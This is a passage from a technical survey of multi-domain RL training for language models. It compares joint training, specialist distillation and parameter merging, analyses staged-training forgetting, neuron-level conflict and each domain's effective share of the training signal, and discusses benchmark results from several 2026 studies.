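objective = α₁ × R₁ + α₂ × R₂ + … + α_D × R_D

R₁ is the model's average reward on problems from the first domain, scored by that domain's verifier, and α₁ is the domain's share of the training prompts. The shares add up to 1.

All the domains share the same parameters, so an update from a coding problem also changes how the model does mathematics. As with interference between single problems, a small update on one domain helps another when the dot product of their gradients is positive and hurts it when the dot product is negative. In a five-domain run, Yu and colleagues found that the helpful and harmful effects were each sizeable but added up to almost zero.

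### Five specialists and one joint model

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained jointly on five domains with specialists trained on one domain each. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate about 14 million example responses, then ran GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The GRPO pool contained 22,056 mathematics problems, 19,169 programming problems, 19,670 multiple-choice science questions, 16,575 prompts with checkable instructions, and 10,229 tasks in which the model acts as a workplace assistant with tools. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, and the joint model trained for 1,000 steps on the whole pool.

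The researchers combined the specialists by distillation. A fresh copy of the starting model wrote answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the specialist in the relevant domain.

LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, and BFCL tests tool use. The fourth column of the table gives the range of scores for the four specialists trained on other domains.

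| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Own specialist | Other specialists | Specialists combined | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 57.6–67.8 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 54.6–60.5 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 57.7–63.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 53.1–54.6 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 46.1–58.5 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
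| IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 78.7–81.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 39.5–40.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 49.6–50.6 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The joint model and the combined specialists performed about equally, averaging 61.2 and 61.6 over these benchmarks and one more. Both beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics and the tool specialist at using tools. If the joint run drew prompts in proportion to the size of each dataset, it saw about 63% as many mathematics prompts as the mathematics specialist and 29% as many tool tasks as the tool specialist. Training on the other domains must have made up for the smaller number of examples.

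Training on mathematics, code and science mostly helped performance across these domains. The mathematics specialist scored higher than the science specialist on GPQA Diamond, 58.5% to 53.8%. The paper suggests that the benchmark depends more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. The science problems' multiple-choice format may also matter, since the verifier rewards correct guesses.

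Tool use improved only when the training data included it. The paper attributes this to the lack of tool calls and multi-turn exchanges in the other domains. The table shows nearly the same pattern for instruction following, where the other specialists gained at most two or three points. The other domains did help when combined with the relevant data, since the joint model beat both the tool specialist and the instruction specialist on their own tasks.

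Transfer can also occur in only one direction. When the researchers merged the mathematics and coding specialists, the merged model scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, up from 77.7% for the mathematics specialist, but 60.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, down from 65.0% for the coding specialist.

A rise in the average can hide losses on individual problems. On AIME 2025, the per-problem scores in the paper show that the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 of the 30 problems, worse on nine and the same on nine, although the paper's text gives 16, 11 and three. The joint model's whole lead comes from four problems, including one where the success rate rose from 5% to 55%. On the other 26, it did slightly worse than the specialist on average.

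### What the joint run saves

Joint training took 10,051 GPU hours, 58% of the 17,230 used to train the five specialists and distill them. Each joint step took more GPU hours than the average specialist step, so most of the reduction came from training for half as many steps. When both approaches used 1,000 training steps in total (200 per specialist), the joint model averaged 61.2 and the combined specialists averaged 57.0.

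Instead of using distillation, a developer can combine specialists by merging their parameters directly, with no further training. Averaging the five sets of parameters gave a score of 53.7, probably because a change that only one specialist made shrinks to a fifth of its size. A method called TIES drops the small changes, then determines whether each parameter should increase or decrease and combines only the changes in that direction. It reached an average score of 61.0, almost as high as distillation.

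According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used joint training, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists and then merged or distilled them. The paper recommends joint training when compute is limited, and specialists when they already exist or when performance in one domain matters most. It also suggests that developers like distillation because they can adjust the weight of each specialist during distillation.

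### Joint models that fall behind

Joint training hurt performance more in two other studies. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on 20,000 prompts from five domains, and the joint model scored below the specialist in every domain. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. The table shows how many points the joint model gained or lost relative to each specialist.

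| Study | Mathematics | Code | Science or question answering | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | +3.3 | −2.0 | +0.4 | instructions +2.1, tools +1.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.2 | creative writing +0.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | −4.1 | −4.9 | −0.6 | tools −5.4, safety −0.2 |

Code is the only domain where the joint model trailed in all three studies. The evidence in *To Mix or To Merge* is thin, because the gap on LiveCodeBench v6 is four problems out of 175.

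Part of the loss may come from less practice in each domain instead of interference between domains. Ding and colleagues gave each domain a quarter of every joint batch and kept the checkpoint from step 1,035, so the joint model had the equivalent of about 259 steps per domain. The selected specialists had trained for 525 steps on mathematics, 600 on code, 705 on question answering and 120 on creative writing. The joint model trailed the specialists in mathematics, code and question answering, where it had practised less, and led in creative writing, where it had practised more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers trained every model until it stopped improving, so more steps might not have closed the gaps.

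Yu and colleagues propose a method that uses the interactions between domains. It splits answers into segments, finds pairs of segments whose gradients help or hinder each other, and adds a term to the loss that strengthens the helpful pairs relative to the harmful ones. This raised the joint model's average from 52.7% to 56.6%, slightly above the specialists' 55.5%, though the joint model still scored 0.8 points below the specialist on tool use.

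### What each stage costs the earlier ones

Ding and colleagues also trained the model in stages, on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Each stage used 5,120 problems and eight rollouts per prompt. Code earned partial credit for the share of tests passed, and a larger language model judged the creative writing against a reference answer. The table gives the scores after each stage.

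| After training on | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| + mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| + question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| + creative writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |

Training on code raised the mathematics score by 16 points, and the mathematics stage lowered the code score by only two. Training on question answering then lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points, and creative writing lowered it by another 2.2. The final mathematics score was lower than it had been after the code stage, before the model had trained on any mathematics, while the code and question-answering scores held up.

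The damage depended on the order of training. When the researchers trained on question answering first and mathematics second, question answering lost only 0.3 points compared with its specialist, and mathematics reached 65.3%. Training on creative writing straight after mathematics did not harm mathematics. In the earlier comparison of easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy schedules, results favoured whatever the models had trained on last. Recency alone can't explain the results here, because code came first and lost little.

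In a smaller test with a Phi model, training on question answering after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 0.6 points, too small a change in a single run to confirm the pattern. The drop in the Qwen model is much larger and appears on all five mathematics benchmarks, but it also comes from one run.

### Where the conflict lies

During joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost perpendicular across the whole model (cosine similarity near zero). By that measure, the two domains shouldn't affect each other much. Ding and colleagues therefore looked at smaller parts of the network.

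Ding and colleagues first compared each specialist with the original model and found that between 77% and 89% of the parameters had hardly changed. In each layer, they then listed the 10% of neurons (individual units of the network) that had changed most in each specialist. For any two domains, fewer than 19% of the neurons on at least one list were on both. They call this overlap weak, although two random lists of this size would share only about 5%. *To Mix or To Merge* also found that different domains changed the same parameters more often than chance would predict.

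The domains overlapped much more in their most active neurons. Of the neurons most active on mathematics or question answering, 51.5% were among the most active on both. For creative writing paired with any other domain, the figure was below 30%. Training on question answering can therefore interfere with mathematics by changing neurons the model uses for mathematics, even if mathematics training had not changed them.

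When code and mathematics training both changed a neuron strongly, they usually changed it in the same direction. The changes from mathematics and question-answering training went in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21, a difference that averaging over the whole network hides.

Ding and colleagues give a second reason why perpendicular gradients don't rule out damage. Let δ be the change in the parameters during the later stage. The change in the mathematics loss is then exactly

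g·δ + ½ × δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the mathematics loss at the end of the mathematics stage, and H is the curvature of that loss, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Once training on mathematics has nearly converged, g is small, so the first term is small whatever the later stage does. The second term can still be large if the loss curves steeply upward in the direction of δ, so even a small change in the parameters can reduce the model's accuracy a lot.

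At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature along the suspected direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along random directions, but by the end of the question-answering stage it had become negative. These measurements only partly support the explanation, because they were taken at single points and the formula depends on the whole path.

### Undoing the damage

To test whether they had found the right neurons, Ding and colleagues undid part of the question-answering stage without further training. They scored each neuron by how active it was in both domains, how much training on question answering had changed it, and how strongly the two domains' updates to it conflicted in direction. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before that stage.

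Restoring 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, or 1.35 points, while restoring a random 1.3% recovered nothing. Restoring 9.8% of the units, including some in the attention layers, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points, but this larger test had no random control for accuracy. Choosing neurons by activity alone also recovered 20% when the researchers took the same number from each layer, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the role of certain layers than of particular neurons.

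More training worked better. Starting from the final model, the researchers trained on mathematics again and kept the checkpoint after 135 steps.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all four stages | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| + mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
| + all four domains again | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
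| Joint training | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |

The refresh restored mathematics almost completely and barely affected the other domains. Its lead in the average score is less than a point, and it took 1,350 steps in total, compared with 1,035 for joint training. It is also unclear whether the model had kept its mathematical skill throughout or had to relearn it. The refresh gained 8.4 points in 135 steps, while the original mathematics stage gained 6.9 points in 180, so the refresh was faster, but not dramatically.

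A developer could also try to prevent the damage. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) record the main directions in which each stage moved the parameters. In later stages, they multiply the part of each update that follows an earlier direction by 1.2 and the part that opposes one by 0.2, and leave the rest unchanged. Their method beat the strongest alternative by about one point on each of two models. It also includes a new way of scoring chat answers, so the lead doesn't show how much rescaling the updates contributed.

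### Does the source of the prompts matter?

These studies change the verifier whenever they change the domain, which makes it hard to tell whether the problems or the rewards cause an effect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on sets of 5,000 prompts from MATH, a collection of questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier or a learned reward model that was never given a reference answer.

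HumanEval in the table is a set of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model acting as judge picks the tested model's answer over another model's.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
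| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Scores in mathematics and code barely depended on the training prompts or the reward. Training on chat raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on MATH itself, though training with the mathematics verifier gave slightly higher scores on AIME. But open-ended conversation improved most with a reward model and open-ended prompts together, and neither was enough alone. A model from earlier work, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

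The choice of judge affects the size of the gap. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%, so the chat-trained model still scored higher.

Different starting models probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and *To Mix or To Merge*, where the mathematics specialist scored almost ten points higher on AIME 2024 than the next-best specialist. Yin and colleagues began with a model that had never learned to follow instructions, so it still had to learn general habits that help in every domain. With only 1,000 chat prompts, its scores had already risen to 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had learned those habits from 14 million examples, so further progress in mathematics depended more on mathematics problems.

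Yin and colleagues argue that the gains reflect better reasoning, because correct but badly formatted answers made up only 1.8% of MATH-500 responses before training. Their argument is weaker for code. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training and 85% to 90% after, while the smaller model started at 58.5%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so learning to present its code in the expected form probably produced much of its gain.

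### A domain's share of the training signal

The weights α₁ to α_D describe how often each domain appears in the data. But zero-variance prompts give GRPO no signal, so a domain that the model mostly solves or mostly fails has less influence than its share of the data suggests. If m₁ is the chance that a group from the first domain is mixed, then

effective share of domain 1 = α₁m₁ / (α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_Dm_D)

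Suppose a batch contains 64 mathematics prompts and 64 coding prompts, with eight rollouts each. The model solves each mathematics prompt half the time and each coding prompt 5% of the time. The formula for mixed groups, 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸, gives the following.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that a group is mixed | 99% | 34% |
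| Mixed groups, out of 64 | 63.5 | 21.5 |
| Share of mixed groups | 75% | 25% |

Code makes up half of the data but only a quarter of the useful groups. If each group is also weighted by Bay and Yearick's multiplier, which is smaller when only one or two rollouts pass, code's share falls to about 20%. The figures would be the same if the model solved the coding prompts 95% of the time.

Each domain's effective share changes during training even if the data don't. If the model later succeeds on 95% of its attempts at mathematics and half of its attempts at code, code accounts for 75% of the mixed groups. A joint run can therefore act like an unplanned curriculum, in which one domain dominates early and another late.

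To calculate a domain's effective share, a developer has to measure how many of its groups are mixed, because the average pass rate isn't enough. If the model always solves half the problems in a domain and never solves the rest, the average is 50%, but no group is mixed and the effective share is zero.

Dynamic sampling doesn't correct the imbalance. If it drops the uniform groups and refills the batch from the same pool, the finished batch is 75% mathematics and 25% code. A developer could keep the domains equal by refilling each one separately. Getting 64 mixed groups from each would then take about 190 coding prompts and 65 mathematics prompts. Raising code to 75% of the data would also balance the number of mixed groups at first, but the right proportion would change as the model improved.

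Other choices in the set-up also shift the shares. Yu and colleagues use a version of GRPO that gives every token in the batch equal weight, so a domain with longer answers has more influence. In the example, if coding answers were three times as long as mathematics answers, the two domains would have roughly equal numbers of tokens in mixed groups. With PPO, the size of the rewards also affects the shares, and Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 when they mixed them with a verifier's. Partial credit for code, which Ding and colleagues used, raises code's share because it creates reward differences within groups that have no complete solution.

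This arithmetic offers another possible reason why code did worse in joint training. If a model failed most of its coding problems, it got less effective practice in code than the amount of code data suggests. That could explain the gap without interference, and training on more code prompts might close it.

### Specializing in skill and specializing in manner

A model can specialize in a skill by getting better at one kind of problem. It can also specialize in a way of responding, which includes how long its answers are, how it formats them, whether it checks them and when it declines to answer. This way of responding can carry over to domains where the skill doesn't help, and a benchmark score often reflects both.

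Some of the transfer in Ding and colleagues' staged run may have come from the model learning to give shorter answers. Before training, their model scored 42.5% on AIME 2025. In the study of answer length by Bounhar and colleagues, the same model scored more than twice as high with a limit of 42,000 tokens as with 16,000, so many of its answers in the staged experiment may have run out of tokens. The training limit was 16,384 tokens, so a model training on code could earn more reward by finishing sooner, which would also help it in mathematics. Question-answering training alone raised the mathematics score by 12 points, and shorter answers explain that more easily than new mathematical knowledge does. Comparing answer lengths before and after the code stage would test this.

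Similarly, the instruction specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* gained almost 12 points on AIME 2024 from training on prompts about features such as keywords, length and format. This was a larger gain than the coding or science specialist made.

Yin and colleagues found that models trained with a reward model wrote longer replies on AlpacaEval as their training prompts became more open-ended. Length doesn't explain all of chat training's advantage, since chat training still scored 77.0%, against 62.8% for mathematics training, on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting. Later training can undo some of the gain. Following chat training with mathematics training and a verifier lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, although MATH-500 rose slightly. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run, including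 83.2% on MATH-500, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

Abstention can also spread between domains, as when training on a few unanswerable mathematics problems made models refuse unanswerable factual questions.

*To Mix or To Merge* also tested how well models judge their own attempts at mathematics, code, science and instruction-following problems. In one test, each model received only its final answer and judged whether it was correct. In the other, it received only its reasoning and judged whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer.

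| Model | Judging final answers | Judging reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics specialist | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Tool specialist | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Specialists combined by distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Joint model | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The joint model solved problems about as well as the combined specialists but was far worse at judging reasoning. The tool specialist judged reasoning best, perhaps because its training tasks required it to check the result of each action before taking the next. The paper takes the joint model's low score as a sign of interference that ordinary benchmarks miss, and suggests that joint training taught the model to rely on superficial patterns in the text.

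On instruction following, the joint model scored only 27.5% at judging reasoning, although about 93% of its answers to such prompts were correct. A judge that approved everything would have scored about 93%, so the joint model must have rejected many correct answers or often failed to give a verdict, which the scoring program counted as a rejection. If most of the verdicts were missing, the model had lost a formatting habit rather than the ability to judge. Counting missing verdicts separately would show which explanation is right.
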